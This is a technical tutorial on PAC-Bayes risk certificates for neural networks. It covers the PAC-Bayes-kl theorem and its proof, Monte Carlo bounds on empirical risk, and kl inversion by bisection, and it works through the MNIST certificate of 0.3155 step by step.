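# PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks: how to compute them by kl inversion and what they guarantee

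## What a risk certificate is and what goes into it

A PAC-Bayes risk certificate is an upper bound on how often a trained neural network will be wrong on new data. It is a single number, computed from the network and a sample of labelled examples, with a stated probability of failure. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from Leslie Valiant's work on learning theory. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over networks, a prior and a posterior, though neither has to be Bayesian in the usual sense. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, were the first to get meaningful numbers from them for networks with far more weights than training examples.

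In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits (60,000 for training, 10,000 for testing). They used a data-free prior, a reference distribution centred on random initial weights that no training image had influenced. The trained network mislabelled 9.5% of the training images. Its certificate was 0.3155, with a failure probability of 0.035. This means the network will mislabel no more than 31.55% of new digits from the same source, a guarantee that fails at most 35 times in 1,000.

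The certified figure is more than three times the network's error on the test images, which was 9.2%. Certificates with data-free priors are still roughly that high. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) tuned three training objectives on the same kind of network and reached 0.315 with each.

Nearly every phrase in the read-aloud version ("barring bad luck", "this network", "the same source") has a technical meaning.

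### Risk, empirical risk and the trouble with training error

"The same source" is the data distribution, an unknown probability distribution over pairs of an input and its label. A sample of n examples is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if every example comes from this distribution and none influences another. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) calls the i.i.d. assumption the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. Its running example is predicting rain from air pressure and cloud cover, where the assumption is reasonable for days that are far apart and not quite right otherwise.

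A loss function scores a single prediction. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk, L, is the expected loss on a new example from the data distribution, so under 0-1 loss it is the probability of a wrong label. The empirical risk, L̂, is the average loss on a given sample. We can compute the empirical risk from the sample, but we can't compute the risk because we don't know the distribution. When the risk is much larger than the empirical risk, the network has overfitted.

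A certificate applies to one particular loss. Small changes in the weights usually don't change the 0-1 loss, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore trained on a bounded cross-entropy, which sets a small minimum for predicted probabilities and rescales the loss to lie between 0 and 1. They then certified the 0-1 error separately. The same MNIST network has a certificate of 0.2033 under the bounded cross-entropy, but this number is not an error rate.

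Training error by itself does not bound a network's error on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of real images with random ones and trained ordinary networks on the result. The networks reached zero training error, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. Test error was at chance because there was nothing to learn. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if these networks were effectively simple, their bad predictions on random labels would have shown up as high training error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent textbook, concludes only that bounds based solely on the architecture are usually too weak. The experiment does not show that deep networks fail to generalise.

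The underlying problem is selection. If 1,000 people each guess the outcomes of ten coin flips, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 62%. Anyone who took that person's record at face value would wrongly conclude that they could predict coin flips. Training makes a similar selection when it searches through weight settings for one that does well on the sample.

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, shows how much this matters. Start with a predictor that someone fixed before looking at the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

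L ≤ L̂ + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.035, the margin is only about 0.005. But it does not apply to a predictor that training chose for its low error on the same sample. The simplest fix is to require the inequality to hold for all M candidate predictors at once, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(M/δ). For a million candidates, the margin is still only 0.012. The MNIST network, however, has about 836,000 weights. If each is a 32-bit number, the network is one of roughly 2 to the power of 26.8 million candidates, and the margin is about 12.4, which is useless for bounding a probability because probabilities never exceed 1.

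Alquier describes log M as the penalty for learning which of M predictors is best. PAC-Bayes bounds replace it with a penalty that depends on how far training moved the posterior from the prior.

### The stochastic network, its prior and its posterior

The theory measures that movement using distributions over weights. A stochastic network (also called a Gibbs or randomised predictor) draws fresh weights from a distribution Q for each prediction, so it may give different answers for the same digit. In the MNIST example, Q gives every weight its own Gaussian distribution, and training adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. The risk of the stochastic network, L(Q), is the average of L(w) over weights w drawn from Q, and its empirical risk, L̂(Q), is the same average of L̂(w). The 0.3155 is a bound on L(Q), not on the risk of the ordinary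 network obtained by fixing the weights at their means.

Training returns a distribution Q over the network's weights, called the posterior. The prior, Q0, is a reference distribution over the same weights. We evaluate the bound on n examples, called the certification sample, and the prior must be independent of this sample. A data-free prior always is, so in the MNIST example all 60,000 training images could serve as the certification sample. A data-learned prior is centred on weights trained on a part of the data kept apart from the certification sample. With either prior, the posterior may depend on all the data.

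The vocabulary misleads people who know Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian prior expresses beliefs, and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior by multiplying in the likelihood of the data. Here the prior is only a reference point. It can be a silly one, and the bound will still hold, though it will probably be large. The posterior can be any distribution at all, with no likelihood connecting it to the prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues draw the consequence that it makes no sense to ask whether a PAC-Bayes posterior approximates the "true" one, because in general there isn't one. (The two notions do coincide in a special case, when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the posterior is the optimal one for the bound.)

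### KL divergence and binary kl

The price of moving from prior to posterior is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(Q||Q0). It is the average, over weights drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how much more probable those weights are under Q than under Q0. For a finite set of networks,

KL(Q||Q0) = Σ Q(w) log( Q(w) / Q0(w) ).

The KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 networks, a posterior spread evenly over 100 of them has a KL of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. A posterior that puts all its probability on one network has a KL of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, which is the log M from the earlier argument with M = 1,000.

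The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Under a Gaussian prior, any exact setting of the weights has probability zero, so a posterior that puts all its probability on one setting has infinite divergence and the bound is useless. This is a large part of why the certificates are for stochastic networks, because some spread in the weights keeps the divergence finite. For the MNIST network, the divergence was about 8,300 nats, or 0.138 nats per training image.

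The binary kl, with small letters, is the same divergence between two coin flips with success probabilities p and q:

kl(p||q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)).

For example, kl(0.1||0.2) ≈ 0.037, while kl(0.5||0.6) ≈ 0.020. Both pairs differ by 0.1, but the kl is larger near zero because error counts fluctuate less when errors are rare. In a certificate, p is the error on the sample and q is a candidate value for the risk. Given p and a limit c, kl inversion finds the largest q at or above p for which kl(p||q) is at most c. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.037, q is roughly 0.2.

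### What the probability of failure refers to

PAC-Bayes theorems hold "with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample". Suppose 1,000 laboratories each collect their own 60,000 digits from the same distribution and run the same procedure. They will get different networks and different certificates, and if δ is 0.025, the expected number of laboratories with a false bound is at most 25. Langford therefore treats such statements as confidence intervals. Once a laboratory has collected its data, its bound is either true or false, and the theorem does not give a 97.5% probability that the network's risk lies below the certified value.

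The 0.035 in the MNIST certificate is the sum of δ = 0.025, for the random draw of the data, and δ′ = 0.01, for the random draws of weights used to estimate the stochastic network's empirical risk. That risk has to be estimated from a finite number of draws (the Monte Carlo method) because nobody can average over all possible weights exactly. Making δ a thousand times smaller, for more confidence in the data part, would raise the certificate only from 0.3155 to about 0.3156.

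A bound of 1 or more is vacuous because it would hold for any predictor. For a long time, bounds for neural networks were usually vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy point out that classical bounds based on network size are already vacuous on MNIST when a fully connected first layer has 72 units. Their certificates, on a two-class version of MNIST, were between 16% and 22%.

A certificate can be non-vacuous and still uninformative. Random guessing on ten digits has a risk of 0.9, for example, so a certificate of 0.95 would be both. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) proposes calling a bound "tight" only if it is of the same order of magnitude as the best test errors reported for the dataset. By that standard, the 0.3155 certificate is informative but not tight.

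### The rival procedure: a held-out test set

A much simpler way to bound a network's risk is to set some labelled examples aside, train on the rest, and count the errors on the examples set aside. The network had no access to these examples, so the selection problem disappears, and it gets each one wrong independently with probability equal to its risk. The number of errors therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the test-set bound is the largest risk under which so few errors would still have probability at least δ. In Langford's example, 38 errors on 100 examples give an interval for the risk from 0.30 to 0.47, at a total failure probability of 0.1. The one condition, stated by Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, is that the choice of predictor be independent of the test set. Applied to the MNIST network's 9.2% error on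 10,000 test images, at the same failure probability of 0.035, the method gives about 0.098, far below 0.3155. The drawback is that the held-out examples cannot be used for training. This hardly matters with plenty of data, but Langford notes that for some natural learning problems, training on those examples would have reduced the risk from 0.5 to 0.

### The steps

In principle, at least, a PAC-Bayes certificate does not require holding data out of training, because the certification sample can also help to train the posterior.

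1. Choose the prior Q0 without looking at the certification sample, and fix δ and δ′.
2. Train the posterior Q. This step may use all the data, including the certification sample.
3. Estimate the empirical risk of Q on the certification sample. Draw many weight settings from Q (150,000 in the MNIST example), average their errors, and add a margin that is too small with probability at most δ′.
4. Compute KL(Q||Q0). For Gaussian distributions there is an exact formula.
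5. Invert. Form the complexity term K = (KL(Q||Q0) + log(2√n/δ)) / n, and find the largest q for which the binary kl between the estimate from step 3 and q does not exceed K. This q is the certificate.
6. State the scope: which stochastic network, which loss, which data distribution, and the total failure probability δ + δ′.

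## The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem and why it holds

The inversion at the end of the procedure rests on a single inequality, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Take a loss with values between 0 and 1, a certification sample of n i.i.d. examples, and a prior Q0 that is independent of this sample. Then, for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, all posteriors Q simultaneously satisfy

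kl( L̂(Q) || L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q||Q0) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The right-hand side is the complexity term K. The risk L(Q) is the only unknown, so the inequality rules out values of L(Q) too far above the error on the sample. For the MNIST network with a data-free prior, KL(Q||Q0) was about 8,300 nats and log(2√n/δ) is about 9.9, so nearly all of K comes from the divergence. The number of weights, the architecture and the training method affect the bound only through L̂(Q) and KL(Q||Q0).

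McAllester's 1999 bound instead added a margin to the empirical risk, roughly the square root of the divergence over n. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, call this a slow rate because the margin shrinks like 1/√n. In 2001 John Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced the difference between the two risks with the binary kl, which brings the margin close to 1/n when errors are rare. Seeger published a much simpler proof in 2002. Maurer (2004) gave the form above, with its 2√n, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*.

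The proof starts from a single network that someone fixed in advance, for which a large gap between sample error and risk is rare. It extends this to an average over the prior, uses a probability bound exactly once, and then gets from the prior to the posterior by algebra. (This is the order of the proof in an appendix to *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026). Maurer's has the same ingredients in a different order.)

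### One fixed network

Pick a network w before anyone draws the sample. Its error on the sample, L̂(w), will differ somewhat from its risk, L(w). Measure the gap by

D(w) = exp( n · kl( L̂(w) || L(w) ) ),

which is 1 when the two agree and grows very fast as they move apart. The claim is that the average of D(w) over all possible samples is at most 2√n.

Under 0-1 loss this is a calculation with coin flips. Write p for the network's risk and C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. The probability of exactly k errors is C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k). When there are k errors, D(w) equals (k/n)^k (1−k/n)^(n−k) divided by p^k (1−p)^(n−k). Multiply the two, and everything involving p cancels:

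C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1−k/n)^(n−k).

The average of D(w) is the sum of these terms from k = 0 to k = n. With two examples, the terms are 1, 0.5 and 1, so the average is 2.5 for every network whose risk is not exactly 0 or 1. This cancellation makes the binary kl a convenient measure of the gap, because the average depends only on n and we can bound it without knowing anything about the network or the data distribution.

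Each term in the sum is the probability that a network with risk k/n makes exactly k errors on n examples, so each is at most 1 and the n+1 terms add up to at most n+1. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) gives this simple version of the argument. But most of the terms are much smaller than 1. For example, a network with a risk of one half has only a small chance of getting exactly half of a large sample wrong. Maurer used Stirling's formula for factorials to show that the sum is at most about √(πn/2) + 2, which is below 2√n when n is 8 or more. For n from 1 to 7, one can check the 2√n bound directly. With 60,000 examples, the simple bound is 60,001, while 2√n is about 490 and √(πn/2) + 2 is about 309.

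Only the logarithm of this number enters the theorem, so the improvement is modest. The earlier version had log(2n) where Maurer has log(2√n), and divided by n−1 where he divides by n. Maurer calls the gain "not spectacular, but significant" when expressed as confidence. With 10,000 examples, a bound that had a failure probability of 1 in 100 now has a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. The change lowers the MNIST certificate by about 0.0001.

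This step uses two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is independence. The binomial formula multiplies the probabilities of the outcomes, which is valid only if no example influences another. Suppose the sample were ten copies of one example and the network's risk were 0.1. With probability 0.1 the network would get all ten wrong, D(w) would be 10 to the power of 10, and the average would be about a billion instead of at most 6.3. Real data are rarely this dependent, but no general repair leaves the formula unchanged.

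The second is the bounded loss. A loss such as the bounded cross-entropy can take any value between 0 and 1, so the total loss is no longer a binomial count of errors. Maurer replaces each loss with a coin flip that has the same mean. For example, a loss of 0.3 becomes a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. This spreads the outcomes to the ends of the interval. Because D(w) is a convex function of the losses, spreading them out without changing their mean cannot lower its average. The coin-flip case therefore has the largest average, and its bound of 2√n holds for all losses between 0 and 1. Ordinary cross-entropy can exceed 1, so it must be capped and rescaled before the theorem applies. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive separate bounds for unbounded losses under other conditions, such as a bounded variance.

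### Averaging over the prior

For every fixed network w, the average of D(w) over all samples is at most 2√n, so it is still at most 2√n when we also average over networks drawn from the prior Q0.

For a given sample, let A be the average of D(w) over networks drawn from Q0. By Fubini's theorem, we can swap the order of the two averages, so the average of A over all samples is also at most 2√n. This is the step that requires the prior to be independent of the sample. If the sample influenced the prior, the networks drawn from Q0 would no longer be fixed in advance, and the bound for fixed networks would not apply to them.

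The example of 1,000 people guessing ten coin flips shows how far the average of A can exceed its limit when the prior depends on the flips. Everyone's risk is 0.5. If the prior picks out one person before the flips, the average of A is about 4.7, within the limit of 2√10 ≈ 6.3. If the prior is instead chosen after the flips to pick out whoever did best, that person has all ten right with a probability of about 62%, and D is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024. So the average of A is above 600.

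With an honest prior, the proof needs one more fact. A is never negative, and by Markov's inequality a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of more than 1/δ with probability at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1−δ,

A ≤ 2√n / δ.

The proof uses δ only in this step, which is also the loosest according to Maurer. Markov's inequality uses only the mean of A, and A may well vary far less than the inequality allows.

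### From the prior to any posterior

The rest of the proof treats the sample as fixed and needs no further assumptions about the data. It turns a statement about the average network under Q0 into one about the average network under Q.

This is easy when the prior gives equal weight to 1,000 networks and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them. That network contributes a thousandth of its D(w) to A, so its D(w) can be at most 1,000 times A. In logarithms, log D(w) ≤ log 1,000 + log A, and log 1,000 is the KL divergence of this posterior from this prior. The general version is the change-of-measure inequality of Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan. For any Q,

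average of log D(w) under Q ≤ KL(Q||Q0) + log A.

To prove the inequality, we rewrite A as an average over Q by multiplying each D(w) by Q0(w)/Q(w). (Any networks that Q0 allows but Q never draws are left out, which only makes the average smaller.) By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. So log A is at least the average under Q of log D(w) − log(Q(w)/Q0(w)), and the average of the second term is KL(Q||Q0) by definition. If Q puts probability where the prior Q0 has none, the divergence is infinite, so the inequality holds but gives no information.

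Since log D(w) is just n · kl(L̂(w)||L(w)), inserting the bound on A gives

n · average of kl( L̂(w) || L(w) ) under Q ≤ KL(Q||Q0) + log(2√n/δ).

This is almost the theorem, except that the left side averages the kl over individual networks, while the theorem uses the kl between the averages L̂(Q) and L(Q). The binary kl is jointly convex, so the kl of the averaged pair is at most the average kl of the individual pairs. For example, kl(0.1||0.2) and kl(0.5||0.6) average to about 0.029, while the averaged pair has kl(0.3||0.4) ≈ 0.022. We can therefore replace the left side by n · kl(L̂(Q)||L(Q)) and divide by n, which completes the proof.

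The replacement loses some information. If one network has a sample error of 0.1 and a risk of 0.2, and another has the two figures reversed, their average sample error equals their average risk. The kl between the averages is then zero, although the first network's risk is twice its sample error. The theorem therefore limits the average risk of networks drawn from Q, and any single network may have a higher risk. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues contrast this with "single-draw" bounds, which Olivier Catoni studied and which hold for one network drawn from the posterior.

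### Why training may use the certification sample

The only chance event in the proof is whether A stays below 2√n/δ, and A depends on the sample and the prior but not on Q. If A is below this threshold, the inequality follows by arithmetic for every Q, including one found by searching the same sample.

The PAC-Bayes bound can fail only on a single set of samples, which has probability at most δ and does not depend on the posterior Q. The bound therefore remains valid when Q is chosen using the sample. Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed predictor does not give this guarantee. The samples on which it fails have low probability for each predictor, but they differ between predictors, so training can select a predictor for which the inequality fails on the observed sample.

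With δ = 0.025, at most 25 of the 1,000 laboratories, in expectation, draw a sample for which A is too large. Each of the others could train a hundred posteriors with different learning rates, compute each one's bound, and keep the smallest. All hundred bounds hold, provided they use the same prior. The laboratories could also train the network by minimising the bound, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did with simplified versions.

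Langford describes the order of events as a game between a learner, who wants to show how much he has learned, and a sceptical verifier. For a test-set bound, the learner must commit to a predictor before the verifier draws the examples. For a PAC-Bayes bound, he commits only to the prior before the draw. He can then choose any posterior after seeing the examples, and the verifier evaluates the bound.

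Maurer's own proof reaches the same result slightly differently. He starts with an arbitrary rule for turning samples into posteriors, bounds an expectation for that rule, and applies Markov's inequality at the end. Since the rule is arbitrary, it could be one that picks a posterior violating the bound whenever one exists. Even this rule fails with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ no posterior violates the bound.

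### Test-set and Occam bounds as special cases

Suppose the prior puts all its probability on one network w, and training leaves it there. The divergence is zero, and what remains is a bound for a network that did not depend on the sample:

kl( L̂(w) || L(w) ) ≤ log(2√n/δ) / n.

Langford's tutorial gives the same inequality for a held-out test set, with log(1/δ) in place of log(2√n/δ). This is the Chernoff form of the test-set bound, which is slightly looser than the exact binomial calculation. The PAC-Bayes theorem also contains a test-set bound, but it is looser than both. For the MNIST network's 9.2% test error and a failure probability of 0.035, the exact calculation gives about 0.097, the Chernoff form 0.100, and the PAC-Bayes theorem 0.104.

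The next case is a finite or countable set of networks, each with its own prior probability Q0(w). A posterior that puts all its probability on w has a divergence of log(1/Q0(w)), so with probability at least 1−δ, every network in the set satisfies

kl( L̂(w) || L(w) ) ≤ ( log(1/Q0(w)) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Apart from the 2√n, this is the Occam's razor bound, which goes back to Blumer and colleagues in 1987. To prove it, we apply the test-set bound to each network w with failure probability δ · Q0(w). The prior probabilities add up to 1, so the chance that any of these bounds fails is at most δ. The name comes from the connection with description length. If a network takes b bits to describe and its prior probability is 2^−b, the penalty is b log 2 nats, so simpler networks get tighter bounds.

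Consider the lucky coin guesser, the one person among 1,000 who gets all ten flips right. Applying the Chernoff form as if this person had been chosen before the flips gives a risk of at most 0.26 at δ = 0.05, but the true risk is 0.5. The Occam bound, with equal prior probability for all 1,000 people, gives 0.63, and the PAC-Bayes theorem, with its additional term, gives 0.69. Both of these bounds hold, but with only ten examples neither could be expected to be much use.

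One reason to use PAC-Bayes, even though the Occam bound is simpler and tighter, is that the Occam bound gives no useful guarantee when weights are continuous, because every single setting then has a prior probability of zero. Rounding the weights to 32 bits doesn't help much, since the penalty for the MNIST network would be about 18.5 million nats, compared with 8,300 for the stochastic network.

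Langford gives another reason. Suppose all the networks in the set are the same predictor under different names. Selecting one of them is harmless, and the test-set bound would be appropriate, but the Occam bound still includes a penalty for the selection. Under PAC-Bayes, a posterior that stays spread over all the equivalent networks has a divergence of zero. Alquier introduces PAC-Bayes bounds as an extension of the union bound, which adds up failure probabilities, to infinite sets, but notes that Catoni considers them more than that.

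### Whether the log(2√n) term is necessary

Both special cases are looser than the bounds they ought to match because of an extra term, log(2√n)/n. With 60,000 examples the term is negligible, since its numerator is about 6.2 nats out of 8,300. But with 30 examples and δ = 0.1, it nearly doubles the bound for a network fixed in advance that makes no errors, from 0.074 with the Chernoff form to 0.145 with the PAC-Bayes theorem.

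The term comes from the sum over error counts. The Chernoff form applies to a single fixed network, and its calculation can be tuned to one particular size of gap. The PAC-Bayes proof instead averages D(w) over the prior, and D(w) has to cover all n+1 possible error counts at once. Maurer also proved that the average of D(w) is at least √n for coin flips when n is 2 or more. A better estimate of that average could therefore remove at most the factor of 2, and he concluded that removing the √n, if possible at all, would take "a completely different path".

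Some bounds avoid the term, or reduce it to log(log n), by multiplying the KL divergence by a constant greater than 1. For neural networks, this usually loosens the bound. A factor of just 1.01 on the MNIST network's divergence would add 83 nats while removing only 6.

Langford asked in 2002 whether the log(2√n) term could be removed, and the most informative partial answer is by Foong and colleagues. They kept the proof but measured the gap between L̂(Q) and L(Q) with other convex functions in place of the binary kl. They showed that no such function, chosen before seeing the data, can give a better bound on average than the PAC-Bayes-kl formula without log(2√n). They did not prove that this shortened formula is a valid bound. It would follow from Catoni's bounds if their parameter could be set to its best value after seeing the data. These bounds have no log(2√n) term, but the parameter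 must be fixed before seeing the data unless a further correction is added. When Foong and colleagues searched numerically for a good comparison function, they got very close to the shortened formula, which suggests, but does not prove, that the formula is valid.

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025) remove the term in a special case in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*. DPI stands for the data processing inequality, a result from information theory that two distributions can't become easier to tell apart when both go through the same processing. The paper compares a setting where the learner picks a network after seeing the sample with one where the network is drawn from the prior, independently of the sample. In the second setting, the test-set bound fails with probability at most δ. The processing reduces each pair of sample and network to whether the test-set bound fails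 for it. The inequality then limits how much more often the bound can fail in the first setting, depending on how much the distribution of pairs differs between the two settings.

For a finite set of networks with equal prior probabilities, this argument gives the Occam bound in the limit, which has no log(2√n) term. In a small experiment with 50 linear classifiers and between 100 and 1,600 examples, the new bound was accordingly tighter than the PAC-Bayes theorem restricted to single networks.

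This is more a new derivation than a new guarantee, since the union bound already gives the Occam bound in a few lines. It also doesn't carry over to certificates for stochastic networks, because the bounds of Guan and colleagues apply to single networks rather than to posteriors over many. Their penalty depends on the smallest prior probability in the set, so a prior that favours some networks over others makes it larger. With Gaussian weights there is no smallest positive probability, and the log(2√n) term has to stay in the formula.

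## From a trained network to a number: Monte Carlo sampling and kl inversion

Computing a certificate from a trained posterior Q takes three steps: bounding the empirical risk L̂(Q) using random draws of the weights, computing K, and inverting the binary kl. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues follow a procedure that John Langford and Rich Caruana devised in 2001. Nearly all the computing time goes into the random draws.

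### Bounding the empirical risk

For the MNIST network, L̂(Q) is an integral over about 836,000 dimensions, so we estimate it by drawing m networks from Q and averaging their errors on the certification sample. This average, p̂, could be below L̂(Q) by chance, so the certificate needs an upper bound on L̂(Q).

This is the same problem as estimating a risk from a test set, with networks in place of examples. Training has finished, so Q no longer changes. The draws are independent, and each network's error lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1−δ′ over the draws,

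kl( p̂ || L̂(Q) ) ≤ log(2/δ′) / m.

As with a test-set bound, there is no log(2√m) term, because we fixed Q before drawing from it. The 2 in log(2/δ′) covers errors in both directions. An upper bound alone needs only log(1/δ′), as in the one-sided version in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, but the difference is tiny.

Inverting this inequality gives an upper bound on L̂(Q), which we can call p. Suppose the drawn networks have an average error of 0.0926, roughly the MNIST network's figure, and δ′ = 0.01:

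| Networks drawn (m) | Budget log(2/δ′)/m | Upper bound p on L̂(Q) | Margin over 0.0926 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0053 | 0.1253 | 0.0327 |
| 10,000 | 0.00053 | 0.1023 | 0.0097 |
| 150,000 | 0.000035 | 0.0951 | 0.0025 |

The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. This can require a lot of computation, since testing 150,000 networks on 60,000 images each means nine billion predictions.

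Much of this computation is needed because the kl bound allows for the worst case, in which each draw is either 0 or 1. But each draw here is a network's average error over 60,000 images, and these averages probably lie close together. In the textbook's extreme example, every observation equals one half, so the sample average equals the true mean, yet the kl bound still leaves a margin that shrinks only like 1/√m.

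Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account, so it could need far fewer draws. If we knew that the networks' errors had a standard deviation of 0.01, it would give a margin of about 0.0025 from 1,000 draws, the same as kl inversion gets from 150,000. In practice we would also have to bound the variance from the draws, which would widen the margin slightly. Another remedy is the textbook's split-kl inequality, which divides the range of possible values into segments and applies the kl bound to each one.

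### Computing K

The second part is arithmetic. For the MNIST network, KL(Q||Q0) is 0.1383 × 60,000 ≈ 8,298 nats and log(2√n/δ) is 9.9, so

K = (8,298 + 9.9) / 60,000 ≈ 0.1385.

Some posteriors, unlike Gaussian distributions, have no exact formula for the divergence. For one such case, *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) describes two further Monte Carlo estimates of the divergence.

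### Inverting the binary kl

The inverse of the binary kl has no known formula, but it is easy to compute numerically. For a fixed p, the binary kl is zero at q = p and rises on both sides, so the equation kl(p||q) = K usually has two solutions, one below p and one above. For p = 0.0951 and K = 0.1385, the solutions are about 0.0094 and 0.3154.

Every value between the two roots is compatible with the theorem. The smaller root is a lower bound on the risk, so the network will mislabel at least 0.94% of new digits. We want the larger root because a certificate has to cover the highest risk the theorem allows. A general-purpose equation solver may return either root, so the search should start at p and only move upwards.

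Above p the kl only increases, which makes bisection reliable. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) describes the method and credits it to David Reeb and colleagues. Start with the interval from p to 1, compute the kl at the midpoint, and keep the half that contains the root. The whole computation fits in a few lines:

```
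invert(p, c):
    lo = p
    hi = 1
    repeat 50 times:
        mid = (lo + hi) / 2
        if kl(p, mid) > c:  hi = mid
        else:               lo = mid
    return hi

p           = invert(p_hat, log(2/δ′) / m)
K           = (KL + log(2√n/δ)) / n
certificate = invert(p, K)
```

The logarithms are natural, and 0 · log 0 counts as 0. For the MNIST network, the first midpoint is 0.548, where the kl is 0.461. This is above K, so the root must be lower. The next midpoint is 0.321, where the kl is 0.145, still slightly above K. Each step halves the interval, and after 30 steps it is narrower than a billionth. The code returns the upper end of the interval because the lower end could be below the root, which would make the certificate too small by a negligible amount.

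Newton's method, which the Entropy-SGD paper suggests, takes fewer steps but needs a good starting point. The kl curve is flat at q = p, so starting just above p can send the next guess far beyond 1. Starting at p + √(K/2) is safe if that value is below 1. It is never below the root, and the curve is convex, so Newton's method approaches the root from above. For the MNIST network, the estimate goes from 0.3582 to 0.3178 to 0.3154.

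### The nested formula

Write kl⁻¹(p, c) for the result of the inversion. The complete certificate is

L(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( kl⁻¹( p̂, log(2/δ′)/m ), K ),

with probability at least 1−δ−δ′ over the draw of the data and the draws of the weights.

The inner inversion gives an upper bound on L̂(Q) that fails with probability at most δ′. With the exact L̂(Q), the outer inversion would give a risk bound that fails with probability at most δ. Replacing L̂(Q) with an upper bound can only loosen the risk bound, because kl⁻¹(p, c) increases with p. The certificate therefore fails with probability at most δ + δ′, which is 0.035 for MNIST.

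### The MNIST certificate

With p = 0.0951 and K = 0.1385, the outer inversion gives 0.3154. The published certificate is 0.3155, and rounding in the published inputs accounts for the difference. The same K applies to the bounded cross-entropy, because the divergence does not depend on the loss. Replacing p with 0.0277, the value Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report for that loss, gives 0.2033, which matches the published certificate.

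The calculation also shows that the published figure of 0.0951 must already include the Monte Carlo margin, and that the raw average over the 150,000 networks was about 0.0926. If 0.0951 were the raw average, the inner inversion would raise it to 0.0976 and the certificate would be 0.319. García-Pérez and colleagues used the same procedure and explicitly label their corresponding figures as bounds.

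With fewer draws, the certificate would have been noticeably worse, at 0.326 for 10,000 networks and 0.357 for 1,000. Without any Monte Carlo error, it would have been 0.312, which is only 0.004 lower. The gap between the certificate and the network's 9.2% test error is much larger, and nearly all of that gap comes from the divergence.

Near these values, an extra 0.01 in p raises the certificate by about 0.0145, and an extra 0.01 in K raises it by about 0.0098. Errors on the sample therefore cost more than their face value. (García-Pérez and colleagues use these rates of change to train networks directly on the inverted bound.)

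### A rule of thumb for networks without errors

When p = 0, the binary kl reduces to −log(1−q), and we can solve for the certificate by hand:

L(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−K).

For small K this is just under K, so a certificate of 1% requires a K of about 0.01. The formula also gives the lowest possible certificate for a given divergence. If the MNIST network had made no errors on the training images, its certificate would still have been 0.129. Even with a perfect sample score, certifying a risk of 5% with 60,000 examples requires a divergence below about 3,070 nats, well under half of this network's.

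The inner inversion gives a p above zero even when the Monte Carlo draws contain no errors. With 1,000 error-free draws, p = 0.0053.

### Closed forms and the crossover at one quarter

Many papers replace the inversion with an explicit formula, usually by lower-bounding the binary kl with an expression that can be solved for q. The formula makes the bound easier to interpret and gives a simple training objective, but its value is never smaller than that of the exact inversion.

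The best-known replacement is Pinsker's inequality, kl(p||q) ≥ 2(q−p)², which leads to

L(Q) ≤ p + √(K/2).

This is a McAllester-type bound, whose margin does not depend on the error rate. A refined version of Pinsker's inequality, kl(p||q) ≥ (q−p)²/(2q) for q > p, gives a tighter bound when errors are rare. Solving it for q gives the PAC-Bayes-quadratic bound, p + K + √(2pK + K²).

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, start from the same refined inequality but introduce a parameter λ between 0 and 2:

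L(Q) ≤ p / (1 − λ/2) + K / ( λ(1 − λ/2) ).

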